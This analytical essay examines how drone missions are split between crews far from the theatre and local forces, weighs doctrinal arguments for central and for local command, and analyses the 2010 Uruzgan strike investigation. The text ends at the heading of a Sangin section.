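# Command, control and coordination when the operators of unmanned systems are far from the theatre

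## How an unmanned mission is divided between distant crews and local forces

In remote split operations, one crew in or near the theatre launches and lands an unmanned aircraft, while a second crew, often on another continent, flies the rest of the mission over a satellite link. A theatre is the area in which a military operation takes place under one senior commander. The US Air Force flies its MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that carries cameras and missiles, this way, and did the same with the smaller MQ-1 Predator before it. The first armed strike flown from another continent took place in 2001, and the practice is still spreading. On 30 October 2026 the Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, opened a control site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, for the six aircraft it leases to US Africa Command. D'Urso (2026), in *GA-ASI Opens Remote Split Operation Facility to Remotely Fly MQ-9s for AFRICOM*,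 reports that the company is moving pilots there from Africa.

The aircraft will continue to fly over Africa, and the missions will continue to serve people there. The arrangement is complicated because the drone crew is only a small part of the workforce. Drawing on historical and ethnographic research, Elish describes the Air Force's version as a network of operators and analysts in the Middle East, Europe, Southeast Asia and the continental United States.

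### Who sits where

The launch and recovery crew works near the runway because it flies the aircraft by direct radio and needs a clear line of sight to it. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* follows a flight by the 432nd Wing, a drone unit based in Nevada ("RPA" is the Air Force's abbreviation for remotely piloted aircraft). The launch and recovery crew takes off, climbs, switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands control to the mission crew in the United States. The mission crew later flies the aircraft back to the base and returns control to the launch and recovery crew for landing.

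A mission crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who points the camera and the targeting laser. An intelligence coordinator keeps them informed about terrain, weather and threats. They work in shifts because the air force wants an aircraft over the same area around the clock. The people at the controls therefore change while the operation on the ground continues.

Video analysts watch the same pictures from yet another location. In the US Air Force they belong to the Distributed Ground System. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beyond Reachback* describes one of its sites as a large darkened room where dozens of people watch video, study maps, talk into headsets and type in chat rooms. The analysts report what the pictures show, such as whether a figure is carrying a gun or a child.

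The air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs air operations across the theatre, decides where the aircraft goes and what kind of mission it flies. The supported troops have a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who is qualified to direct aircraft in attacks near friendly forces, and a ground force commander, who commands the troops and usually decides whether to ask for a strike. Either may be out of sight of the target. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, another account from inside the 432nd Wing, places the ground team in a joint operations centre, so the local participants can also be working from a room with screens.

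This layout is changing. Munguia, in *SLR*, explains that crews used the direct radio link for manual take-offs and landings because of the delay in the satellite link. With automatic take-off and landing, the autopilot flies the aircraft, the mission crew supervises by satellite, and only maintenance staff with a portable control station need to be at the airfield. The 432nd Wing intends eventually to stop manual take-offs and landings. *Air Force Conducts First of Its Kind Combat Refuel of CENTCOM Drone*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a special operations squadron in Florida has already used the method in combat, when its Reaper refuelled from a transport aircraft in Southwest Asia and took off again to continue its mission.

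### From the camera to the commander and back

Suppose a Reaper's camera picks up two men digging beside a road that a patrol will use in an hour. The picture travels by satellite to a ground station, then through land networks to the mission crew's screens. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction, citing a 2005 report by the Dutch research organisation TNO. The pilot therefore sees the men as they were up to a second ago, and the link alone adds a total of half a second to two seconds between an event on the ground and the aircraft's response to the pilot's command.

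The video analysts see the digging too. One of them types a line into a chat room, the coordinator reads it and tells the pilot, and the pilot radios the JTAC. The JTAC then tells the ground force commander, in person or over another radio. The observation has been passed on four times, once as text and three times as speech, and each person relaying it could easily have shortened it or made it sound more certain, for example by changing "possibly digging" to "digging".

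There are good reasons for distant crews and local forces to coordinate by text chat. Material collected by Public Intelligence describes chat as effective where connections are weak or intermittent and the users are many and scattered. Chat also leaves a written record, unlike radio speech, which is lost unless somebody writes it down, so an incoming shift can read what the last one saw.

Video can bypass some of the relays. A JTAC with a suitable receiver can watch the aircraft's video directly, as a French JTAC does beside a Reaper pilot in a photograph taken at an air base in the United Arab Emirates (U.S. Air Forces Central, 2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine, in its history of these receivers, describes a JTAC who heard a set of coordinates over the radio, compared them with the video in his eyepiece and realised that another JTAC had got them wrong. The video came from a B-1, a bomber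 with its crew on board. In an earlier case from Afghanistan, the crew of a gunship could not see a Predator's video and had to take directions from people who could. The attempt to talk the crew onto the target "became a screaming match". The trouble started with wrong coordinates in the first case and unshared video in the second, rather than with a pilot on another continent.

In Thompson's account, the ground force commander works with a military lawyer and a targeting specialist, who estimates the likely harm to civilians and property. If the strike looks lawful and fits the guidance from higher command, the commander seeks approval from the first one-star general in the chain of command. The joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) then reads the pilot a plan and a "9-line", a standard message with the details of the attack. The pilot briefs the sensor operator, receives clearance and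 fires, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target until the missile hits.

All this checking, asking and approving takes anything from a few minutes to several hours. A link delay of a second or two adds very little to that, and a faster link would not shorten the time people spend on these steps. The delay does matter for work that depends on hand and eye, such as landing an aircraft, and experimenters have measured its effects on performance. It has also begun to shrink. Seapower's *GA-ASI Flight Tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* says the manufacturer reported a significant reduction in early tests of satellites in low orbit.

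The approval chain is not unique to drones either. The officers Thompson interviewed insist that any strike with a JTAC follows the same process, whichever aircraft drops the weapon. They were describing the procedure as designed, for the wing's own public affairs office, so their account is weak evidence of how crews behave when a mission goes badly. It does show that a fighter pilot overhead also depends on a JTAC's words and a ground commander's judgement. Many of the relays would exist even if the drone crew worked next to the runway.

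A distant crew makes the mission more dependent on the network. A technician quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Communications network impacts intelligence* said that without the network, the information does not reach the soldier who needs it. If the control link breaks, a condition called lost link, the aircraft follows instructions that its crew stored in advance.

### One crew, three superiors

Military people use "command" and "control" more narrowly than everyone else does. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), command is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is authority over part of what subordinates or other organisations do. Commanders can delegate it in different amounts, and three arrangements matter here:

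- Operational control is authority to organise and employ forces, assign tasks, set objectives and give the direction a mission needs. It excludes logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation and unit training.
- Tactical control is narrower. It covers the detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres needed for an assigned task. Whoever holds operational control holds tactical control as well.
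- Support is a relationship in which one force aids, protects, complements or sustains another. Commanders use it where neither kind of control would be appropriate. In direct support, a force may answer another force's requests without going through a higher headquarters each time.

The Nevada crew's home wing trains it, disciplines it and manages its careers, under what the Air Force calls administrative control, but its mission comes from outside the wing. The commander of the joint operation normally gives the theatre's air commander operational control of Air Force units, and the air operations centre uses that authority to assign daily tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the general pattern, in which forces belong to one service but are assigned to a combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or function.

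The ground force commander, whose troops the crew is protecting, ordinarily receives support and has no power to discipline the crew or send it to another province. During a strike, however, the crew waits for the ground force commander's decision and the JTAC's clearance. Air Force doctrine calls the JTAC's activity "battle management", although the job title includes "controller" and, in everyday speech, the JTAC controls the aircraft. The doctrine reserves "control" for authority passed from one commander to another.

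A crew can answer to its wing for conduct, to the air operations centre for where it flies, and to a ground commander for what it does once there. A crewed aircraft may have a similar set of superiors, but for an unmanned one their locations are unusual. The wing has its own operations centre, which looks after crews, weather and aircraft so that the mission can proceed. The supervisors physically nearest to the pilot may therefore have the least to do with the decision to fire, and the officer who makes it may never have met the pilot. In North Dakota the pilots have no wing. They work for General Atomics, itself a subcontractor, which takes the place of the home unit.

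### When the task fails and the purpose does not

Because orders go out of date, armed forces use statements of commander's intent. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take their definition from Australian doctrine, which describes commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The end state is the situation that should exist when the operation is over. In mission command, which is built on such statements, the senior commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to act. The Australians summarise this principle as "what not how". Hepworth and colleagues trace mission command to the Prussian army of some 150 years ago. The US Air Force made it the central principle of its doctrine in 2021.

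In an invented example of how this should work, a ground force commander asks for a drone to watch a bridge until dawn so that a supply convoy can cross the river safely. At three in the morning, floodwater damages the bridge, and the convoy turns towards a ford eight kilometres upstream. The task of watching the bridge is now useless, but its purpose, a safe crossing, can still be achieved if somebody moves the camera to the ford.

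A mission crew that knows about the convoy can switch from the bridge to the ford, or at least propose it, whereas a crew given only coordinates and a finishing time will follow its orders and keep filming an empty bridge. Even a crew that knows the purpose must be told that the convoy has turned, and it needs permission to fly to the ford, which may lie in airspace that the air operations centre has given to another aircraft. If the crew changed shift at two, the outgoing crew must also have told its replacements the purpose.

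Air Force doctrine lets subordinates modify their tasks to achieve the commander's intent, but only the commander may change the purpose. The same publication criticises recent practice, in which commanders reduced this freedom to bargains of the form "if this, then you can do that". A footnote concedes that there are no existing mechanisms for a commander to find out that a subordinate has misread the intent or the limits of delegated authority. The text recommends some, including the back-brief, in which subordinates explain to the commander how they understand an order. This is a short conversation for people in one building, but a crew in Nevada and a company commander in a valley need a connection, a common language of abbreviations and ten quiet minutes, and the time may be the hardest to find.

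### Why forces adopted the arrangement

The official reasons for keeping crews far from the theatre are mostly practical. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists fewer people at the forward base, control of many flights consolidated in the United States, and simpler logistics. It also lists simpler command and control. That is plausible for the officer who has to find crews for the flights, but the ground force commander, who communicates with the crew through relays, might disagree.

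Cost and staffing also affect where crews are based. At the North Dakota opening, Senator John Hoeven said the move would save Africa Command more than $10 million a year, though he had worked to bring the site to the state and so had an interest in promoting it. An older comparison with the US Army shows where savings can come from. The Army kept the crews of its Gray Eagle drones in the theatre and rotated them home. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told C4ISRNET that this was inefficient because only 33 per cent of the Army's operators were flying missions, while the other two-thirds were in the United States on leave or in training. The Army was by then trying out remote crews, and Ukraine has since set up remote control rooms.

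Safety is the most obvious reason to base crews far from the theatre. A crew in Nevada is out of reach of most weapons an enemy could fire at an airfield in the theatre. Munguia cites keeping aircrew and equipment out of contested areas as a reason to remove the launch and recovery crew as well.

Distance also lets a force move aircraft between theatres without moving the people who fly the missions. In October 2026, *What Will Growing MQ-9 Presence Mean for SOUTHCOM?* (South, 2026) discussed a reported surge of Reapers to US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, where they could expand intelligence gathering on drug cartels. The aircraft and some ground staff have to travel, but a mission crew can report to the same building as before, though it will have a different air operations centre, different rules and a ground commander whose habits it does not know.

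Elish warns against treating this division of work as the natural next step in technology. She argues that particular political and technical choices, going back to the Cold War and Vietnam, made it possible to break the work of war into separate tasks handled through computers. The practical reasons above fit that view well enough. They explain why a force would want to divide the work, but not how doing so affects judgement.

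This division creates three problems. A crew may carry out a strike or a surveillance task correctly and still damage the commander's wider aim, because the people who understand that aim are somewhere else. Oversight may weaken when the officers who train and discipline a crew are not those who direct its missions. A crew may also misread what a commander wants when the intent arrives through several relays, and this problem is worse if the recipient is an autonomous system. Pilots overhead and soldiers on the spot also lose sight of the aim, escape supervision and misunderstand orders, so other causes must be ruled out before any of these failures is attributed to the division.

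## Arguments for central and for local command of remote crews

American soldiers and airmen argued about who should command the aircraft that watch over ground troops long before crews flew them remotely from Nevada. In December 1918 a board of US artillery officers collected opinions on how well airmen had observed for the guns in the First World War. Floyd (2013), in *Airborne Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, quotes several critical replies. One brigadier general thought the airmen preferred fighting other aircraft to reconnaissance. Others wanted aircraft permanently under a division or corps. Those pilots flew in the same theatre as the guns, so soldiers' distrust of aircraft not permanently assigned to them predates remote operation.

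The modern dispute conflates two choices, who commands the crew and where the crew sits. The Air Force puts its drones under a theatre-wide air commander and flies them from home, while the Army has traditionally given drones to its divisions and sent the crews with them. But an air commander could also keep tight control of crews based beside the runway in the theatre, and a division could command a crew in Nevada. Buchanan (2010), in *Joint Doctrine for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an Air Force major's paper for the Naval War College, treats the choices separately and argues that the Army should also fly its drones from home.

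### One commander for all the aircraft

The Air Force argues for central command because more units want a drone than can have one, and a long-range aircraft could serve any of several units. Only a headquarters that sees all the requests and commands all the aircraft can rank the requests and assign aircraft accordingly. If each division owns a few drones, one division's drone may circle over a quiet area while a neighbouring division fights without any. Airmen call this dividing airpower into "penny packets", after a remark by the British air marshal Arthur Coningham about the battle of Kasserine Pass in the Second World War. Ground commanders there could not call on more aircraft than their own allotment.

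Buchanan doubts that the lesson of Kasserine applies to Iraq and Afghanistan. At Kasserine the Allies faced massed armies and German aircraft, whereas the insurgents posed little threat in the air. Battalions and brigades made over 80 per cent of the requests for drone coverage in Iraq and almost all of them in Afghanistan. Because the needs were so local, he argues, central control got a great deal of flying out of the fleet but too often failed to give battalions coverage when they needed it. His criticism carries more weight than a soldier's would because he was an Air Force officer criticising his own service's method.

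His efficiency figures favour his own service. About 85 per cent of the Air Force's drone operators and aircraft were supporting the wars, compared with about one-third for the Army, which is close to Scharre's figure. The figure for Air Force aircraft comes from the Air Force Association, which promotes the service's interests. But most of the Air Force's advantage comes from keeping crews at home and leaving the aircraft in place, and a division that owned distant crews could have much of that advantage too. The same goes for switching crews between theatres, as when a sandstorm stops flying in Iraq and a crew in the United States flies a mission over Afghanistan instead.

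Since he wrote, the Air Force has replaced "centralized control and decentralized execution", its rule until 2021, with centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. One air commander still holds the authority and sets the priorities, but can pass planning and coordination to subordinates elsewhere. Mulgund, in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, attributes the change to the prospect of an enemy able to attack headquarters and cut communications. The ground commanders had a different complaint, and under distributed control a battalion could still lose its drone, though a different officer would make the decision. The foreword to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) acknowledges that centralisation prevailed "at all levels" over the last few decades, whatever the doctrine recommended. The Mitchell Institute's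 *Distributed Judgment* (2026) finds that the decentralising principles have still not been fully put into practice.

### Aircraft that belong to the unit

The Army's case for local command rests on what a crew already knows about the units it supports. Floyd retells a story from John David Blom, who wrote a history of drones for an Army press. An Army drone crew that belonged to the division it served spotted a roadside bomb. The operator knew a convoy was heading that way, warned the convoy's commander and marked the target with a laser for helicopters to attack. Blom adds that a crew in the United States would have found the bomb but might not have known to warn the convoy.

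Floyd, himself an Air Force officer, objects that Blom offers no support for this. He counters with a scene by Colonel Jason Brown, a former Air Force intelligence commander. In it, an analyst thousands of miles away notices an ambush forming in Afghanistan, and her warning reaches the convoy's JTAC through the pilot of a U-2 spy plane. Brown asks his readers to "imagine" the scene, so it is not much better evidence than Blom's claim. The two stories agree that a warning gets through when somebody watching knows the convoy is there and how to reach it.

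A crew that belongs to a unit can learn by sitting in on its planning, but central scheduling makes this harder. The air operations centre works from an air tasking order, a schedule that takes 72 hours to prepare in full according to Floyd and 96 according to Buchanan. Floyd quotes General Raymond Odierno and two co-authors, who described units in Iraq that learned at best three days ahead whether they would have a video drone, and at worst lost it at the last minute. Air Force intelligence officers responded with mission-type orders, which give a crew a purpose to support instead of a list of targets chosen days earlier. Floyd sees these orders as a possible middle way. They avoid the problem of outdated target lists, but a higher headquarters can still take the aircraft away.

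Another argument for local command is that operators get to know the troops they support. One Army unit in Iraq paid contractors $1 million a month for 80 hours of flying, or $12,500 an hour, in a small crewed Cessna with cameras like a Predator's. The unit's officer praised the contractors because they "lived with us" and attended his morning briefing. An Army sergeant told an interviewer that operators are a little more dedicated when they know the people going out on the mission. He was defending his own branch, but his point is serious because it concerns effort as well as knowledge.

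Floyd's longest case is about the limits of familiarity. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee had known his cavalry commander, J.E.B. Stuart, since Stuart was a cadet who spent weekends at the Lee family home. Stuart still lost touch with Lee on the march to Gettysburg in 1863, when Lee needed him to find the Union army, and their years of trust did not help once they could no longer talk. Floyd blames uncertainty, chance and the enemy as much as Stuart's pride.

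Joint doctrine allows for the Army's preference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019) excludes from joint air tasking any flights that a service component conducts as an integral part of its own operations. A division's drones can therefore work for the division, though they still need airspace. According to Buchanan, the usual solution in Iraq and Afghanistan was to reserve a column of air over the unit's ground, which kept other aircraft out and the unit's drones in. Who should have authority over crowded airspace remains unsettled, and a recent U.S. Air Force advisory lists it among the questions for future planners.

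### Two units want the same aircraft

Suppose company A is about to search a village at dawn. A Reaper has watched the village all night, and its crew has learned which houses are occupied and which gate people use. Twenty minutes before the search, patrol B, from another division, drives into an ambush 15 minutes' flight from the village.

Under central command, the air operations centre sends the Reaper to B. If B is losing men, this is probably right, and nobody has to ask A's permission. But A must then search the village without the Reaper's surveillance or call off the search, and it loses a crew that has spent the night learning about the village. The crew is new to B's situation and has to learn where the friendly troops are in the middle of a firefight. The duty officer who made the decision may know that A has planned a search but not that its soldiers are already among the houses.

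If A's division owns the aircraft, the search goes ahead with a crew that knows the plan, and B gets help only if A's superiors offer it. Those superiors are responsible for A's soldiers and know exactly what A would lose, but they know very little about B. They may therefore keep the aircraft even when any outsider would send it to B.

A similar case occurred near Balad in Iraq on 15 June 2007. An F-16 crashed at midnight, and the air commander diverted a Predator from an Army unit to search for the pilot. The Army's liaison officer objected that the Predator's original mission was critical and that an Army Hunter drone was already over the crash site. Buchanan considers the Hunter inadequate because it could not exchange data with the air operations centre. His account, which rests on one interview, omits what the Army unit lost, so readers cannot judge whether the diversion was worth it.

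*Improving Command and Control of Unmanned Systems* (Neall, 2010) opens with the battle of Wanat in Afghanistan, where nine American soldiers died in July 2008. Citing CBS News, Neall writes that headquarters had diverted their surveillance drone to a higher priority despite signs of an attack. The drone might not have saved them. Neall, a naval officer, concludes that the commander whose operation the drones support should have operational control of them, and that the air commander should only coordinate the airspace.

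His remedy changes less than it seems to, because he also wants authority kept high enough for the commander to weigh one part of the theatre against another. A general in charge of all the ground forces could still take A's drone and give it to B. The general would presumably understand both fights better than an airman, but might be slower to release a drone for a missing pilot. Buchanan would instead leave the air commander in charge and place Army officers in the air operations centre who are senior enough to influence its decisions. Either reform might help A, but neither depends on where the crew sits, since a crew in a tent at Balad would get the same order to leave.

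### Generals who watch the video

The dispute so far concerns who assigns the aircraft, but live video also makes it possible for a senior officer to direct the crew and the troops minute by minute. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) begins with a four-star general who proudly described watching two hours of Predator video, ordering a strike on a compound and choosing the size of the bomb. In another of Singer's interviews, a special forces captain recalled that a brigadier general four levels above him used drone video in Baghdad to tell him where to place individual soldiers.

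Singer grants that the temptation for commanders to direct strikes themselves is reasonable, because they know their own intent best and will take the blame if a strike kills civilians. His practical objections are that a general doing a captain's work leaves the general's work undone, and that junior officers who always wait for permission will reach high rank without having made decisions. Live video also misleads commanders who see only part of the scene. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, commanders watching live video mistook al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain for Americans, because the plan had Americans there.

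Many of Singer's examples come from anonymous interviews, and officers remember interference more readily than a useful intervention. The examples show that commanders interfere, but not how often, or whether it does more harm than good. Such interference is not confined to the Air Force or to distant crews. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, as saying of his own service that "we micromanage and overly specify everything". Giving a division its own drones does not stop the division commander from interfering by video. The think tank CEPA also warns that when commanders direct fights by video, their radio and network traffic lets an enemy find and destroy their command posts.

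One argument for central command is that some tactical decisions have strategic consequences. Mulgund lists politically very sensitive operations, covert missions and high-value targets among the cases that may need direction from above, even if tactical effectiveness suffers. Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, goes further, arguing that too little oversight has done far more damage to American operations since the Second World War than too much. His historical evidence is mainly about relations between civilian leaders and the military, so it applies only loosely to a general and a drone crew. He does give one example from within the Army, whose study of the Iraq war found that senior commanders failed to spread successful tactics from one brigade to another. Lamb attributes this partly to an exaggerated fear of micromanaging.

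Under Lamb's test, seniors should override a subordinate when their wider view reveals a danger to the whole enterprise, but not when they are only drawing on their own past experience. By this test, Singer's general should not have chosen the bomb based on the video alone. He would have had good reason to stop the strike if he knew that the compound's owner was about to change sides. The test is harder for a general to apply to himself, because he will feel just as sure of his wider view when he has misread the video. An investigator can apply it afterwards by asking what the senior officer knew that the crew and the ground commander did not.

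Central authority can fail even when no drones or video are involved. The Air Force's 2023 doctrine describes French peacekeepers under artillery fire near Bihac, in Bosnia, in March 1994. Two crewed NATO A-10s arrived within minutes, but the UN official who had to approve an attack took hours, and the aircraft never struck. The doctrine also describes the bombing of Hanoi in 1972, when planners at a headquarters in Nebraska repeatedly sent B-52s in from the same direction and at the same altitude. The crews over the target knew that this was contributing to their losses.

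### Who can correct the crew

Overseeing a drone crew is a problem of delegation. Anyone who delegates a task needs to see how it is carried out, judge whether the result served its purpose, and be able to reward or correct the people who did it. Remote split operations divide these abilities among different people. A supervisor in Nevada can stand behind the pilot, watch the screen and hear the crew's tone of voice, and has the home wing's power to reward or correct them. But the supervisor may not know that the compound on the screen belongs to the district's only friendly elder. The ground commander may know this, and will meet the elder's family the next day, but cannot reward or correct the crew.

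A crew has reason to care about what its own wing can measure, such as correct procedure and accurate shooting. It could therefore satisfy everyone with power over its members' careers while serving the ground commander badly, even if no one is negligent. The opposite danger is that a crew has too many bosses. An Air Force colonel told Singer that at each location involved in a Predator mission, "each commander thinks he's in control of you".

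The 2023 doctrine contains the elements of this account but does not apply them to drone crews. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and those who must answer for things they cannot control tend to take authority back. A general who cannot discipline a distant crew, but expects to be blamed for its mistakes, therefore has a motive to micromanage it by watching the video and giving the orders personally.

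Crewed aircraft divide authority in much the same way, and distance may improve supervision, since a supervisor can stand behind a remote crew but not behind the pilot of a single-seat jet. But distance could remove the informal substitute for formal power, the conversation in which a platoon leader tells the pilot face to face what went wrong. Joint training could replace some of it, but Floyd cites a 2010 finding by Congress's audit office that Air Force drone personnel and Army units had few opportunities to train together. If the delegation account is right, sending the ground commander's verdict on each mission to the crew's wing should improve matters, even if the crew stays in Nevada.

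### What each argument predicts

A simple comparison of Air Force and Army crews cannot settle any of this. When Floyd and Buchanan wrote, the services differed in who commanded the drones, where the crews sat and whether the operators were qualified pilots or enlisted soldiers, all at once. The arguments do lead to different expectations about particular cases:

- If central command works as the Air Force says, its aircraft should reach the more urgent fight sooner, and unit-owned drones should sometimes circle over quiet ground while a neighbour goes without. Its typical failure should be a unit that loses its drone at a bad moment.
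- If shared planning and habitual contact are what matter, a distant crew that has worked with one battalion for months should read its commander's intent almost as well as a crew next door, and better than a local crew that arrived yesterday.
- If distance itself does the damage, the distant crew should still do worse after both crews have had the same briefing, the same information and the same time with the unit.
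- Singer's argument implies that live video brings more intervention from above, slower decisions and mistakes about whatever lies outside the picture. A video feed from a crewed aircraft should have the same effect.
- On Lamb's view, the costliest failures should be those in which a senior officer had relevant knowledge and did not step in. Interventions that bring new information should help, and those that rely on the crew's own video should not.
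- If oversight fails through divided delegation, errors should persist where the people who see the consequences cannot correct the crew, and should become rarer once their verdict reaches someone who can. Borrowed crewed aircraft should show the same pattern.

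## Investigations of strikes in support of ground troops

Outsiders can seldom check such expectations against a real strike, because air forces rarely release recordings of their crews at work. The main exception is a strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army investigated it and compiled some 2,000 pages of findings, interviews, maps and logs, including a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) describes these papers as the only public record of a military drone crew's work during a live operation.

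Two later investigations help in judging what the Uruzgan papers show about distance. One covers a drone strike that killed two Americans in Sangin in 2011, and the other a strike by a crewed B-1B bomber that killed five Americans and an Afghan in Zabul in 2014.

### Uruzgan: three vehicles before dawn

At about three in the morning, helicopters landed a small US Special Forces team and some 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod, where they hoped to find a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles driving south towards the village.

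The vehicles carried shopkeepers, students, people with medical appointments and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a people whom the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety, as Gregory explains in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of a reconstruction of the strike. A Predator joined the gunship. The Predator's mission crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and its video analysts were in Florida. The ground force commander, an Army captain in Khod, could not see the vehicles and depended on what aircrews told the JTAC beside him.

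The gunship ran short of fuel and left at 5:34. At about the same time, the Nevada crew thought they saw a rifle and the analysts reported a "possible weapon". The pilot immediately told the JTAC. Two minutes later the analysts reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and then two children. According to Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to see children and so slow to see a rifle. He passed the message on as "two possible children". The analysts' messages about the children, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to McHale, did not include the word "possible".

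At 5:41 the pilot told the JTAC, without consulting the analysts, that he had seen the "potential use of human shields". He had seen only a scuffle, or perhaps a man helping a child into a car. About two hours later the JTAC asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, the pilot radioed "early teens", and the analysts now reported only one adolescent. The JTAC replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

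Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets flew over the vehicles, which then turned west, away from Khod. The JTAC wondered aloud whether they were fleeing or "flanking" (circling round to attack from the side). In Florida, the senior analyst, who was plotting their route on a digital map, typed that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" ("blue" means friendly). The intelligence coordinator in Nevada replied that the jets had spooked them. Nobody passed the analyst's assessment to the JTAC. The pilot later told McHale that assuming a threat was the conservative call, because it kept the troops safe.

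At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were then an estimated 11 to 21 kilometres from Khod. Even at the lowest estimate, the vehicles were farther from Khod than when the gunship crew first saw them. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. All were civilians, and a search of the site found no evidence of a hostile force.

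### What the command posts knew and did not pass on

The special operations headquarters in Kandahar showed the Predator's video on a large screen all night. The duty officer had been in the post for three weeks, and the three more senior officers who could have helped him were asleep. He acknowledged the reports from Khod and watched the video. Nobody made an entry in the log for two hours from 5:36.

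One request was seriously distorted as it passed between headquarters that were all inside Afghanistan. The ground force commander had asked for an "AirTIC", an unofficial request for aircraft in case fighting started ("TIC" stands for troops in contact). By the time the request reached the Kiowa helicopters' base, it had become an ordinary TIC, a call for help from soldiers already under attack. The crews took off believing that the Taliban were about to overrun their comrades.

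After eight o'clock, Captain Brad Cowan, the headquarters' lawyer, watched the same video and advised against a strike because the vehicles were moving away, he had seen nothing hostile, and he thought anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. At 8:20 Colonel Gus Benton telephoned from the next higher headquarters, at Bagram, and pressed for an attack. He believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod, but he had not looked at a map and had missed the marker on the video that showed their direction. The officers in Kandahar resisted and arranged for other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

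The officers in Kandahar did not tell the captain in Khod. His Special Forces team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, the officers had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada. The crew would then radio the JTAC, who would ask the captain to turn on a satellite phone. The Kiowas attacked while the officers still thought they had time. The captain insisted that he had reported his decision to them between 8:20 and 8:30. McHale's team could not check this because the transcripts they received stopped at 6:50.

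Two command posts took 12 hours after the strike to report probable civilian casualties, which they should have reported immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The coalition commander, General Stanley McChrystal, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers.

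The drone crew were not among the six. As an Army investigator, McHale could criticise an Air Force crew but could not recommend disciplining them, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to look into their conduct. This is consistent with the argument about divided oversight, since McHale had studied the crew's mistakes most closely but had no power to correct them. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) quoted the service's chief of staff as acknowledging that "mistakes were made", and pointed out that the drone had not fired any weapons.

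### Where the accounts put the cause

According to the official summary, the ground force commander was patient, but others wasted the time this gave them. The drone crew reported inaccurately and played down any sign that the vehicles were not an attacking force, and the command posts failed to analyse the information they had. In the full report, McHale described a "Top Gun" mentality among the crews at Creech and a desire to use force.

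The crew's squadron commander protested to McHale's team that the JTAC had been leaning towards a strike before the crew said anything. Gregory thinks both men had a point. In his reading, people on the ground and in the gunship had already decided what the vehicles were, and the crew joined in enthusiastically and made the threat seem greater. He therefore attributes the cause to the whole network, including the parts in Afghanistan. Gregory (2012) had earlier suggested in *From a View to a Kill* that the trouble with Air Force drones in Afghanistan might be the sense of closeness to ground troops that video gives their crews. The pilot's idea of a "conservative" call fits that suggestion well, since he was thinking of the soldiers in Khod and not of the people on his screen.

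Holder argues that the cause lay in how the crew and the JTAC went about establishing that a strike was permissible. The rules of engagement required hostile intent, so they looked for weapons, men of fighting age and tactical movement as signs of it. In his view, they gave all their attention to these criteria and never seriously considered that the travellers might be harmless. He does not accuse them of knowingly targeting civilians. His argument would apply equally to a crewed aircraft, and he accepts that he cannot tell from a single case how common the pattern is.

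Holder's account fits events in Nevada and Khod better than those in Florida and Kandahar. Cowan applied the same rules and opposed the strike because of them, so attention to the rules cannot be the whole explanation, though it may matter a great deal whether people consult them before or after making up their minds. Cowan was new to the video, while the crew had been watching it for three hours and looking forward to an attack.

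Whether people were right did not depend on how far they were from the vehicles. The best assessment of the vehicles' movements came from Florida. Cowan, in Kandahar, and Benton, in Bagram, were both in the theatre, but only Cowan was right. The gunship's crew had flown over the vehicles and wanted to fire on them.

Separation determined who could communicate with whom. The analysts could type to the coordinator in Nevada but had no link to the JTAC. They also could not hear what the pilot was telling the ground force commander, so they had no way of knowing that their most important message had not been passed on. That failure depends on a divided crew, but a pilot overhead could make the other errors too, such as mistaking an object for a rifle, treating prayer as a sign of the Taliban (as this crew did) or deciding that people with no visible weapons must be hiding them.

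Five months earlier, in September 2009, the local commander made the mistake in a crewed strike near Kunduz. Two F-15 crews saw crowds around two hijacked fuel tankers and proposed flying low to disperse the crowds. The German officer in charge, who was at a base ten kilometres away, declared troops in contact and ordered the attack, although no coalition troops were near the tankers. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140.

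### Sangin: four sites and 29 minutes

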